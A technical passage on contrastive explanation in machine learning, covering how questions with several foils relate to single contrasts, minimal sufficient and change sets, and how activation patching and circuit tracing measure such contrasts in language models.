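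If any sufficient set counts as an answer, the reduction therefore passes the strictest test. But this standard is too weak, since the set of all features is always sufficient. Researchers usually ask for a minimal set, from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, or for a smallest set, which has the fewest features of any sufficient set. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set may have more features than a smallest one.

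### The reason that separate answers can miss

An invented classifier uses three yes-or-no features: stripes, a collar and a short muzzle. It labels every striped animal "cat". An animal without stripes is a "fox" if it has no collar, a "dog" if it has a collar and a long muzzle, and a "cat" if it has a collar and a short muzzle. The input picture shows an animal with all three features, so the output is "cat".

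| Question | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cat rather than fox | {collar}, {stripes} | {collar, stripes} |
| Cat rather than dog | {short muzzle}, {stripes} | {short muzzle, stripes} |
| Cat rather than dog or fox | {stripes}, {collar, short muzzle} | {collar, stripes}, {short muzzle, stripes} |

Suppose we answer the question about fox with the collar and the question about dog with the short muzzle. Each answer is correct and as short as possible. Together they give {collar, short muzzle}, which is a correct and minimal answer to the joint question but not the shortest one, because the stripes alone exclude both foils. If we answer the question about dog with the stripes instead, the combined set {collar, stripes} is not minimal, because the collar is unnecessary.

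We can fix the second case by going through the features one at a time and removing each one if the rest are still sufficient. This reduces {collar, stripes} to {stripes}. It does not help with {collar, short muzzle}, because if we remove either feature, a foil is no longer ruled out.

The two single answers also don't determine whether a shorter joint answer exists. Suppose a second classifier ignores stripes. It outputs "fox" when there is no collar, "dog" when there is a collar and a long muzzle, and "cat" otherwise. {collar} and {short muzzle} are again correct single answers, but no single feature excludes both foils. The same single answers can therefore go with different smallest joint answers, so the reduction fails the second test when we ask for a smallest set and allow only one answer per foil.

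The sizes of the smallest single sets limit the size of the smallest joint set. A joint sufficient set has to exclude every foil, so it is at least as large as the largest of the smallest single sets. The smallest joint set has at most as many features as all of those sets combined. If each foil can be excluded with one feature, the smallest joint set has one or two features for two foils, and could have anywhere from one to 999 for 999 foils.

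Knowing every smallest answer to each single question would still not be enough to find the smallest joint answer. Suppose there are three foils, each excluded by a different feature, and a further pair of features excludes all three. The smallest single answers are the three separate features, which combine into a set of three. The smallest joint answer is the pair, but it is not among the smallest answers to any single question, because each foil on its own can be excluded with one feature.

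### What the complete lists determine

The complete lists of minimal sets, including the longer ones, contain the information we need. Any minimal sufficient set for the joint question excludes fox, so it contains some minimal set *A* that excludes fox. It also excludes dog, so it contains some minimal set *B* that excludes dog. The union of *A* and *B* already excludes both, so the minimal joint set contains nothing else. We can therefore find all the minimal joint sets by taking the union of every set on one list with every set on the other and discarding any result that contains a smaller one.

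The example has four combinations: {collar, short muzzle}, {collar, stripes}, {short muzzle, stripes} and {stripes}. The second and third are not smallest sets because they contain the fourth. This leaves {collar, short muzzle} and {stripes}, the two joint sets in the table.

The calculation is even simpler for change sets. We pool the lists for the separate foils and discard any set that contains another. If the answer to a single-contrast question is taken to be the complete list of sets, the reduction passes the second test for both kinds of set.

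A hitting set for a list of sets contains at least one feature from every set on the list. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal change sets, and vice versa. The theorem builds on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that *S* shares no feature with some change set. All the features in that change set are free to vary, so the output can change and *S* is not sufficient. If *S* shares a feature with every change set, the features outside *S* do not contain a complete change set, so varying them cannot change the output. In the example, the stripes belong to both joint change sets, so they hit both. A sufficient set without the stripes needs the collar to hit one and the short muzzle to hit the other.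 *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) illustrates the theorem with a list of three rules that yields the same pattern of sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues warn that their theorem covers only the question "why this output rather than anything else?", not questions that name a foil. In our example, the only minimal change set for fox is {collar, stripes}. The collar hits this set, but keeping the collar guarantees only that the output is not "fox", so the network could still output "dog" instead of "cat". A sufficient set against one foil only has to rule out that foil, so we can apply the theorem to each foil separately by treating the network as if it had just two labels, such as "fox" and "not fox".

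The joint lists do not determine the single lists. If we swapped the labels "dog" and "fox" throughout the classifier, both joint lists would stay the same, but the collar would exclude dog and the short muzzle would exclude fox. The first test therefore fails even when the lists are complete.

Pooling the contrasts can also remove a feature from the explanation. Suppose that losing the collar would turn "cat" into "fox" and losing the stripes would turn it into "dog", but that changing the ears as well would swap these results. The minimal change sets for fox are then {collar} and {ears, stripes}, and those for dog are {stripes} and {ears, collar}. The joint list contains only {collar} and {stripes}. The ears matter to each single contrast but not to the merged one, because they only decide which foil replaces "cat". They don't appear in any joint sufficient set either, since, as Marques-Silva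 (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal change set. This parallels the case of the drooping ears, which moved probability from fox to dog and left cat's unchanged.

The joint list can also be far longer than the list for any single contrast. Suppose there are ten foils, and each has a single minimal change set of two features that no other foil uses. Each single contrast then has two minimal sufficient sets, one for each feature in the pair. A minimal joint set takes one feature from every pair, so there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such sets.

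### Changing the output to whichever foil is nearest

The problem of the missed common reason does not arise for change sets. A set can bring about "dog or fox" exactly when it can bring about at least one of them, so the smallest change set for the compound foil is the smaller of the smallest sets for "dog" and for "fox". Finding it therefore requires only one smallest set for each foil, not the complete lists.

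Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use this shortcut in their experiments in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. Two of the methods they test against their own, DiCE and one by Wachter and colleagues, search for an altered input with a particular new label. When any other label will do, they run these methods once for every other class and keep the result that alters the fewest features.

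Some methods look only for the nearest class. In *Explanations Based on the Missing* (2018), Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the smallest addition to an input that lets any other class overtake the original one. The foil is whichever class gets ahead first. The method answers "what would it take to get a different output?" well, but the foil may not be the one the questioner had in mind.

The same work also looks for a small part of the input that the network labels the same way as the whole input when everything else is left blank. This condition is weaker than sufficiency, which requires the label to stay the same however the rest is filled in.

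In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018), van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues let the user name the foil. They train a small decision tree on examples near the input to separate the foil from all other labels. They then find the branch that the input falls into and the nearest branch that ends in the foil, and report the conditions on which the two differ. For several foils, one could grow a tree for each, or merge the foils and grow a single tree, which would give the contrast with whichever foil is nearest. Either way, the explanation describes the tree, so it holds for the network only as far as the tree imitates the network well.

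The shortcut does not work for sufficient sets. A set of features that excludes the nearest foil can leave other foils possible, just as the short muzzle excludes dog but not fox. We take the same risk when we measure log-odds and use the runner-up to represent all the foils.

Merging the foils also affects which features we have to hold fixed. A change set lists features for which some new values would produce a foil, but it doesn't include those values. Ignatiev and colleagues add the values and a list of other features that must stay as they are for the change to work. The remaining features may then take any value. In the running example, if we remove the stripes and give the animal a long muzzle, the output is no longer "cat", whether or not there is a collar, so we can ignore the collar if we only need a different output. If we need "dog" in particular, we have to keep the collar, because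 without it the output would be "fox".

### When every foil has to overtake the fact

So far a change has had to bring about only one of the foils, but sometimes all of them have to score higher than the fact. Suppose an application shows the two highest-scoring of three labels. To remove "cat" from the display, a change has to make both "dog" and "fox" score higher than "cat".

We can work out the size of the change when the boundaries between labels are flat, as they are in the space of a classifier's last internal representation. Suppose that dog would draw level with cat after a change of length 1 in the direction $u_1$, and fox after a change of length 1 in the direction $u_2$, where each direction is the shortest route to the boundary. Let $a$ be the angle between them. A joint change $\delta$ has to satisfy

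$$u_1 \cdot \delta \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad u_2 \cdot \delta \ge 1$$

Adding the two conditions gives $(u_1 + u_2) \cdot \delta \ge 2$. The vector $u_1 + u_2$ has length $2\cos(a/2)$, and the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|\delta| \ge \frac{1}{\cos(a/2)}$$

A change of exactly this length, pointing halfway between the two directions, meets both conditions.

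| Angle between the directions | Length of the joint change |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2 |
| 170° | 11.5 |

At 180 degrees no change can reach both foils, because every step towards one is a step away from the other. The single changes have length 1 in every row, so their lengths do not determine the length of the joint change. Adding the two single changes does not reliably give the smallest joint change either. At 60 degrees their sum has length 1.73, which is longer than necessary. At 120 degrees it has length 1 and covers only half the distance to each boundary.

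If the single answers include both the direction and length of each change, we can calculate the angle from them, and the reduction passes the second test. If they include only lengths, the reduction passes the third test once we add the angle. In pixel space, a deep network's boundaries usually curve, so an angle measured at one point may not give the right length.

The single changes can also differ in length. In the earlier projection example, the internal representation was (1, 2), cat's gap over dog was the first number, and its gap over fox was the sum of the two. The shortest change that brings dog level with cat subtracts 1 from the first number. The shortest one for fox subtracts 1.5 from both numbers and has length 2.12. This change also takes the gap over dog from 1 to −0.5, so cat no longer leads either foil, and the shortest joint change is the same length as the change for fox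 alone.

At that point, however, the network would output "dog", which leads fox by 0.5. To bring fox level with both other labels, we have to move to (0, 0), a distance of 2.24. A foil can thus overtake the fact without becoming the output, so the answer to "why cat rather than fox?" depends on whether we are asking why fox didn't score higher than cat or why fox wasn't the output.

### Why several foils can make a problem hard

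In the stripes example we could find the common reason by inspection. With many foils, finding one can be very difficult, even if every single-contrast question is trivial.

Suppose that each foil has one minimal change set. Any single feature in that set is then a smallest sufficient set against the foil, so we can answer each single question immediately. The smallest joint answer is the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every change set. Finding it is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so the running time of every known exact method grows explosively in the worst case. The difficulty comes entirely from requiring the joint answer to be as small as possible. If we accept a longer answer, we can take one feature from each foil's change set.

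Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi, in *CXAD*, found a similar jump in difficulty in anomaly detection, where software picks out unusual cases for people to investigate. They explain the software's choices as a whole by finding what distinguishes the group of anomalies from the group of normal cases. Two versions of the task require only a single explanation, and exact algorithms solve them in linear or polynomial time. A third version, for data with many types of anomaly, requires several explanations at once. They show that this version is computationally intractable, and solve it in their experiments with integer linear programming, a general-purpose optimisation method. The result shows that a problem can be easy for one contrast and hard for several, but it does not transfer directly to a question with one fact and several foils, because the contrasts here set several kinds of fact against one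 normal group.

Even one foil is hard to explain under a stricter standard of explanation. *Why this and not that?* describes each label by a logical formula and looks for the shortest reasons that account for the fact and for the foil. For example, a classifier labels a large bird with a beak pouch, white body and webbed feet "pelican". It labels a small bird without a pouch "seagull" if the bird also has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The smallest change that would turn the pelican into a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it small. But the shortest complete reason for "seagull" is that a bird has no pouch, is small and has a grey wing, so minimal changes and minimal reasons can differ even for a single contrast.

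When the foil is "anything else", the minimal-change version of the problem gives a smallest change set. The framework allows any formula as the foil, so "dog or fox" can also be a single foil.

Several of these problems, including versions restricted to simple lists of conditions, are complete for the class $\Sigma_2^p$. The task in such problems is to decide whether some choice works in every possible case, and computer scientists believe the hardest of them are harder than NP-complete problems. The complexity of the unrestricted versions for a single input remains open. A compound foil is a longer formula, so merging foils does not move these problems into a harder class.

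The framework also includes the shortest description that is true of everything with one label and false of everything with another. In the stripes example, "stripes or a collar" separates all cats from all foxes, and "stripes or a short muzzle" separates all cats from all dogs. Joined with "and", these descriptions mention four features, counting stripes twice. "Stripes, or both a collar and a short muzzle" is equivalent and mentions only three. Here too, a reason repeated across separate answers can appear just once in a joint answer.

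The researchers tried their implementation on decision trees that classify irises, wines and types of glass. The trees used four to seven yes-or-no conditions. Each test compared two classes picked at random, so none involved several foils.

### Exact answers for small networks

Finding even one minimal sufficient set for a neural network takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) start with all the features fixed and try to free them one at a time. At each step they use a verifier, a program that can prove facts about a network, to check whether any values of the freed features would change the output. If not, the feature stays free. This takes one verifier call per feature, and each call requires solving an NP-complete problem.

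The verifier checks only whether the output can differ from the fact. This covers all the foils at once, because the output changes whenever any foil scores higher than the fact. For a named foil, the verifier also has to check that the foil scores higher than every other label.

A minimal set found in this way may be larger than the smallest one, so Bassan and Katz also calculate a lower limit on the size of a sufficient set. If changing one feature alone can change the output, every sufficient set must contain that feature. If changing two features together can do so, every sufficient set must contain at least one of them. These requirements together give the lower limit. If the limit is 5 and the set found has 7 features, that set is at most 1.4 times as large as necessary.

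This lets us use single contrasts without the complete lists. Any change set for one foil is also a change set for the compound foil, so a few small change sets for different foils limit how short the joint answer can be. In the stripes example, {collar, stripes} and {short muzzle, stripes} show that the joint answer needs at least one feature and that only the stripes could be enough alone.

Bassan and Katz tested their method on networks that recognise digits and clothing, where it often ran 40 per cent faster than existing tools. They still describe scale as a major difficulty.

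In experiments from 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks on 21 tables of data, with between 7 and 60 input features and between 2 and 11 classes. Each network had hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and between 273 and 1,121 adjustable parameters, whereas ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million. For each of the 3,755 predictions, they found a minimal change set and the features that must stay fixed for it to work. This took 0.31 seconds on average and less than 28 seconds in the slowest case.

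The change sets had a median of one feature and a mean of 2.06. Minimal sufficient sets against all the other classes were much larger, with a mean of 19.7 features in datasets that averaged about 27. A sufficient set against one named foil might be considerably smaller, because every set that is sufficient against all the other classes contains a sufficient set against each of them.

The change sets were minimal but not always the smallest possible. DiCE, run once for each other class, found a change with fewer features in about a fifth of the comparisons on neural networks. However, its results lack the guarantee that Ignatiev and colleagues provide, which covers a whole range of inputs.

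Finding every minimal set takes much more computation than finding one. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the minimal sets for models made of many small decision trees on six datasets. The average number of minimal sufficient sets per prediction ranged from 1.8 to 59.2, and the average number of minimal change sets from 2.0 to 66.8. These numbers are manageable, but all six datasets have only two classes, so each prediction had only one foil.

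For tree models, the 2026 work also tried to list every altered input that changes the output while altering as few features as possible. One prediction had 17,697 such inputs, and 428 of the 3,755 searches did not finish within five minutes. Finding a single change set and its fixed features took about two seconds on average.

### Concepts in place of pixels

We can find smallest sets of features for larger networks if we replace pixels with a smaller number of meaningful features. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, describe a picture by concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". They obtain a direction for each concept from CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, and translate between CLIP's internal representation and the classifier's. They can then erase chosen concepts from the representation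 of a picture and see whether the label changes. For some pictures of ships, the label stayed "ship" when they erased every concept except "harbour".

They applied this to five classifiers with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. Checking every combination would be impossible, so they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original label. If so, one run of the network is enough to check a set. To test whether some concepts are sufficient, they erase all the others at once. If the label stays the same, erasing only some of those others wouldn't change it either. They report experimental support for the assumption.

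The check works because the foil is "any other class". It can fail for a named foil, even in the stripes example, where the assumption holds for "cat". Erasing the stripes and the short muzzle gives "dog", but erasing the collar as well gives "fox". If we erased all three features at once to test whether erasing some or all of them can give "dog", we would wrongly conclude that it cannot. The merged question is therefore easier to compute here than one of the single questions, so we cannot assume that splitting a question reduces the computation needed to answer it.

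Canizales and colleagues obtained long but incomplete lists of minimal sufficient sets. For pictures that one classifier correctly labelled "car", an algorithm based on the hitting-set theorem found an average of 42.5 sets per picture before reaching its limit of 250 rounds. When they also tested sets that had worked for other car pictures, the average rose to 547.7, so the first search had found fewer than a tenth of the sets they eventually knew about.

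If we build a joint answer from single ones and the list for even one foil is incomplete, the missing entry may be the common reason. Combining the lists would still produce a set that excludes every foil, but it might not be the shortest. To find a short joint answer, it is safer to merge all the foils into one and search directly.

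## Questions that contrast outputs, inputs and models together

Every foil so far has been another output for the same input. People also ask why a language model ranked "Paris" above "Rome" after one prompt but not after another, or why the new version of a classifier gives "cat" when the old version gave "dog". These multi-position questions can be reduced to single contrasts, but usually not to the most obvious ones, which change only one thing about the actual case.

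### The score that two contrasts leave out

Suppose we ask why a network gave output A rather than B on this prompt rather than another. The two outputs and two prompts make four combinations, each with its own score. In an invented example, A scores 5 and B scores 3 on the actual prompt. On the other prompt, A scores 4 and B could score either 4 or 2.

| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Gap, A over B |
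|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Other prompt, if B scores 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Other prompt, if B scores 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The question is why A's lead is larger on the actual prompt. We can measure how much larger it is by the double difference, which is one gap minus the other:

$$D = (z_A - z_B) - (z'_A - z'_B)$$

Here $z$ is a score on the actual prompt and $z'$ is a score on the other one. If B scores 4 on the other prompt, *D* is 2, and the change of prompt removes A's whole lead. If B scores 2 there, *D* is 0 because A leads by the same amount on both prompts, so there is no difference to explain.

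Two single contrasts start from the actual case, which scores 5. Changing only the output lowers the score by 2, to 3, and changing only the prompt lowers it by 1, to 4. Neither difference depends on B's score on the other prompt, so the two together can't determine *D*. If the effects of the two changes added up, B would score 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 on the other prompt. The double difference is the amount by which B's actual score there exceeds this prediction.

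The reduction works if we instead choose single contrasts that compare A with B once on each prompt. Subtracting one gap from the other gives *D*, so the reduction passes the second test. It fails the first, because gaps of 5 and 3 would give the same *D* as gaps of 2 and 0. The question "Why A rather than B?" presupposes that the network gave A. If it gave B on the other prompt, we have to ask "why B rather than A?" there and reverse the sign of the answer.

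Comparing A's scores across prompts can also be misleading. If we add 10 to both scores on the other prompt, we end up comparing 5 with 14 instead of 5 with 4, even though the probabilities, the gaps and *D* stay the same. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-2, where the raw logit of the predicted token is around −100. A method that divides this number among the words of the prompt mostly explains an arbitrary offset. The paper instead uses a logit difference where there is a natural foil, and otherwise subtracts the average logit of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes the offset, but the score then measures the token's average lead over the vocabulary, with every other token counting equally as a foil.

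### More than two positions

A question may contrast the output, two words of the prompt and the network at once. If a question has *k* such positions and each has one alternative, there are $2^k$ combinations, each with a score, but only *k* of them differ from the actual case in a single position. Ten positions, for example, give 1,024 scores but only ten single contrasts. These contrasts determine the other scores only if the effects of the changes add up.

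To measure what all the changes do together beyond what they do separately or in smaller groups, we add the scores of the combinations with an even number of changes and subtract those with an odd number. For two positions this gives 5 − 3 − 4 + 4, or 2, as before. For $k$ positions the sum includes all $2^k$ combinations, and each single contrast covers only two, so we need at least $2^{k-1}$ single contrasts. That number is enough, because we can compare the two outputs once for every setting of the other positions. The reduction still passes the second test, but with ten positions it takes 512 single contrasts.

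Whether the effects add up depends on whether we measure them in log-odds or probabilities. Suppose two words in a prompt each raise the log-odds of A over B by 2, from a starting point of 0. The log-odds are 2 with one word and 4 with both, so on this scale the words act independently. A's share of the two outputs' combined probability goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and to 0.98 with both. The first word added contributes 0.38 and the second only 0.10, so the words appear to interact, each reducing the other's effect.

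### Two questions that share a generalisation

Comparing the outputs once on each prompt corresponds to Gijsbers's contrast of parallels, in which the question about Smith and Jones splits into one about each man, and the same generalisation answers both. Gijsbers also tries this split on Adam and the apple, but asking both why Adam ate the apple and why he did not throw it away sounds redundant, because an answer to the first question already answers the second. Explaining Smith's illness, by contrast, does not answer the question about Jones.

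Suppose a network outputs A on one prompt, where A leads B by 2, and B on another, where B leads A by 3. We ask why it outputs A rather than B on the first prompt and B rather than A on the second. The double difference is the sum of the two leads, 5. The network is the shared generalisation, since the same weights produce both outputs.

Correct explanations of two outputs may not explain why the outputs differ if they only name features. Suppose that whiskers add 4 to cat's score relative to dog's, and a leash subtracts 2. In one picture the animal has whiskers and a leash, so cat is ahead by 2. In the other it has a leash but no visible whiskers, so dog is ahead by 2. "Because of the whiskers" correctly explains "cat", and "because of the leash" correctly explains "dog". But both animals wear a leash, so the whiskers account for the whole double difference of 4.

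Gijsbers's requirement of a shared generalisation deals with this problem. If we apply the rule "whiskers outweigh a lead" to both pictures, the relevant difference is whether the whiskers are visible. If the explanations name features, the reduction therefore passes the third test, and the added information is the rule that connects the two answers. If they give numerical attributions for both pictures, we can subtract one list from the other, which gives 4 for the whiskers and 0 for the lead, so the reduction passes the second test.

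Chance makes the split less secure. Only a few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so on some theories Smith's syphilis does not explain his paresis. It may still seem to explain why Smith rather than Jones developed it, because Jones did not have syphilis and so could not have developed paresis. Gijsbers thinks both explanations are good, but says readers who disagree can require a full answer to only one of the two questions, as long as the shared generalisation allows an answer to the other.

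This alternative matters for language models that draw tokens at random. Suppose a model emits a token on one prompt, where its probability was 0.03, but not on another, where its probability was almost 0. We can explain well why the token did not appear on the second prompt, but we can only show that it was possible on the first. Under the alternative, this is enough to answer the question about the pair, even though one of the two separate questions has no adequate answer, so the reduction fails the first test.

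### One question about two situations

We can also treat the pair as one question instead of splitting it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) does this with structural causal models. Such a model has a set of variables and a function for each variable it determines, which computes that variable's value from the others. A situation is a model together with the values of its external inputs. There is only one situation to explain when the foil is hypothetical, but there are two when we ask "why P here but Q there?", because both outcomes occurred.

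Miller considers rewriting the second kind of question as "why P this time and Q last time, rather than the same outcome both times?" This treats the pair of outcomes as a single fact, with the compound foil "P both times or Q both times". He concludes that this assumes too much, because it requires P and Q to be incompatible. People may also reasonably ask why two different situations had the same outcome.

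The rewriting also loses information when the outcomes do differ. Suppose cat leads dog by 1 in one picture, and dog leads cat by 3 in the other. The easiest way to get the same label both times is to change the first output to "dog". An explanation that deals only with the nearest foil would therefore cover only the first picture, whereas Gijsbers's split requires an answer for each. The compound foil also leaves out the possibility that the two labels were swapped.

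Miller's own definition keeps the two situations separate. An answer is a pair of causes with nothing in common, one that helps to produce the outcome in the first situation and one that helps to produce the outcome in the second. His example is a simple classifier of insects and spiders. One picture shows a bee, which has a stinger and four wings, and another shows a fly, which has no stinger and two wings. Both have six legs and five eyes, so the answer omits these features even though they help to cause each output. In our example, the answer would omit the lead around the neck for the same reason.

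Miller also proves that if we transfer all the differences in such an answer from one situation to the other, the outcome changes to match. The classifier would label a bee with no stinger and two wings "fly". Removing only the stinger, or only two of the wings, would give "unknown", because the classifier outputs that for any animal not in its table. This is another case in which changing one position at a time doesn't show what happens when we change both. Miller's answer includes both differences, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

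Philosophers have also classified contrasts by what varies. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish three kinds:

- A property contrast asks why an object has one property rather than another.
- An object contrast asks why one object has a property while another object has a different one.
- A time contrast asks why an object has a property at one time and a different property at another.

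In Miller's classification, a property contrast involves one situation, while object and time contrasts involve two. For networks, a property contrast compares possible outputs for the same input. An object contrast can compare two inputs or two networks, and the classification doesn't distinguish between these. A time contrast is always a contrast between inputs, weights or random draws, because a fixed network that gives its highest-scoring output will give the same output for the same input whenever it is run.

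### Swapping activations between two prompts

Researchers use activation patching to find out which parts of a language model are responsible for a difference between prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers store the activations, which are the numbers that each component of the model computes.
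2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and they record its output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but they replace one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

They then measure how far the patch moves the output back towards "Paris". Writing *g* for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised score is

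$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the gap, and 1 means it restored the gap completely. The denominator is the double difference. If the gap is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a patch raises it to 1, the recovery is 0.5. If the gap is 2 on both prompts, the denominator is 0, so the score is undefined, which is reasonable because there is no difference to recover.

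Patching gives each component a score, but the scores don't have to add up to 1. For example, if either of two components is enough on its own to restore the whole gap, each scores 1 and the total is 2.

| Components with clean activations | Gap, Paris over Rome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the first | 2 |
| Only the second | 2 |
| Both | 2 |

If we patch clean activations into the corrupted run, each component has a recovery of 1, for a total of 2. If we instead patch one corrupted activation into the clean run, the gap stays at 2, and neither component seems to matter. Researchers have used both directions, and each is misleading for this model unless we also patch the two components together.

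Real components can also depend on each other. Zhang and Nanda patched several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at once and compared the result with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. The highest effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger when they patched the layers together. In their main comparison, it was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers.

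### The second prompt is part of the question

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the best-known uses of patching, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the foil is "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the foil's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 per cent of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent.

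If one sentence had exactly these average values, "John" would have a probability of about 1.4 per cent, and all the remaining tokens together would have about half. The right name's joint log-odds against everything else would be about −0.04. The model would therefore strongly favour the right name over "John", but the probability that it gives either name would be only about half. Wang and colleagues traced the choice between the names to 26 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Their explanation assumes that the answer is one of the two names, and does not cover why the model would give a name.

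For their contrasting prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They used a more selective form of patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen paths through the network. They found three heads that copy the right name to the output and directly raise its lead, and two that lower it.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the search with a different second prompt, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" so that "John" became the right answer. Measuring the same logit difference, they found only one of the three heads that copy the name. When they instead changed the two names in the first part of the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that with the repeated name swapped, patching traces the right answer, either as a name or as a position in the sentence. Changing the first two names but keeping their positions shows where the model processes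 the names themselves. The output contrast is "Mary" rather than "John" in both cases, so the different results come from the choice of second prompt.

Some researchers use random noise instead of a second prompt, adding it to the numbers that represent the key words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the mechanism under study. In the heads that copy the name, 0.58 of the attention normally went to the right name, but with noise, 0.26 went to the right name and 0.21 to the other. In tests of factual recall, the measured effect of the middle layers also peaked two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommend using a realistic second prompt where possible, though they don't claim that the results with noise are wrong. A realistic prompt also makes the question clearer, because we know what the model is supposed to do in the other case.

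### What the metric leaves out

How researchers measure the output also affects which components they find. One option is the probability of the right answer, which contrasts that answer with all the others. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because probability cannot fall below 0. After they swapped the repeated name, the original right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a harmful component could lower that average by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important only if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two harmful heads had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it. When they used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005 and they missed both. They found both heads with either kind of prompt when they measured the logit difference instead.

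The problem comes from the probability scale, not from having many foils. Like the logit difference, the joint log-odds against "anything else" would have no lower limit and could also reveal a harmful head. Zhang and Nanda have a separate reason for naming one foil. A head might raise the logits of all names equally, which would help "Mary" against "anything else" but leave the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. That head does matter if we want to know why the model gave a name at all.

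The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In the tests of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower", with the tokens in its middle. When they used noise and measured probability, patching the last token had 1.74 times the total effect of patching the middle ones. When they measured the logit difference instead, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens appeared more important.

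Zhang and Nanda also tested the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the output probabilities with those of the clean run. It doesn't single out a fact or a foil, so a component can score well by restoring any part of the original distribution. They consider it reasonable for finding circuits, but we can't tell from it alone whether the component favoured "Mary" over "John".

### Several outputs on each side

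A question can have a set of outputs in place of a single fact. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. They measured the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the others:

$$\sum_{y > 32} p_y - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y$$

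Over 10,000 sentences with different start years, the average difference was 81.7 percentage points. In the contrasting prompts, the last two digits of the start year were changed to 01, so almost any end year was valid. The question is then why the model prefers years after 32 to earlier ones when the war begins in 1732, compared with when it begins in 1701.

This merged contrast doesn't follow from the contrasts between individual years. For a war that begins in 1732, 67 two-digit endings are later and 33 are not. If every year's probability rose by 0.001 and the probability of other tokens fell to compensate, the differences between pairs of years would stay the same, but the merged difference would rise by (67 − 33) × 0.001 = 0.034. The reduction passes the third test if we also include the total probability of all the years. The measure also differs from the joint log-odds. Probabilities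 of 0.5 and 0.1 for the two sets have the same difference as 0.7 and 0.3, but the log-odds are 1.61 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second.

Hanna and colleagues identified a small circuit and tested it by giving the real prompt only to the paths in the circuit and the 01 prompt to the rest of the model. The merged difference was then 72.7 points, compared with 81.7 in the full model. The single contrast between the year just after the start year and the year just before it was 8 points, compared with 6.0 in the full model. Testing both contrasts therefore showed that the circuit reproduces most of the model's overall preference for later years but exaggerates the difference between the two years next to the start year.

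### Which outputs circuit tracing explains

More recent tools trace an output back through many small features of a network. In circuit tracing, which Anthropic presented in 2025, researchers replace parts of a language model with approximations whose features are easier to interpret, then graph how these features affect each other and the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the output nodes of such a graph as the logits of candidate next tokens. If each candidate has its own node, we can contrast two candidates after the graph is built by subtracting the contributions to one from the contributions to the other.

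Other tools explain a single combined number. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit and then explains it in words. The system works backwards from the sum of the highest few logits, a choice for which the paper cites the 2025 work. Adding the logits finds features that support the leading candidates, including features that don't distinguish between them. In the running example, cat and dog have the two highest logits. The collar contributes 4 to their sum and the short muzzle contributes 1, although only the muzzle favours cat over dog.

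The tools then remove minor features to keep the graph readable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that together explain 80 per cent of the effect on the final logit. If we applied the same limit to the sum of the cat and dog logits, the collar alone would reach it, and we would discard the muzzle. We could then no longer answer "why cat rather than dog?" from the graph. Subtracting the logits before removing minor features is safer.

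*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) proposes a method that contrasts prompts as well as answers. It passes "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately to find a direction that distinguishes them. It also runs "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and records how each component's activation changes between the two. A component counts as part of the circuit if this change lines up with the direction from "Rome" to "Paris".

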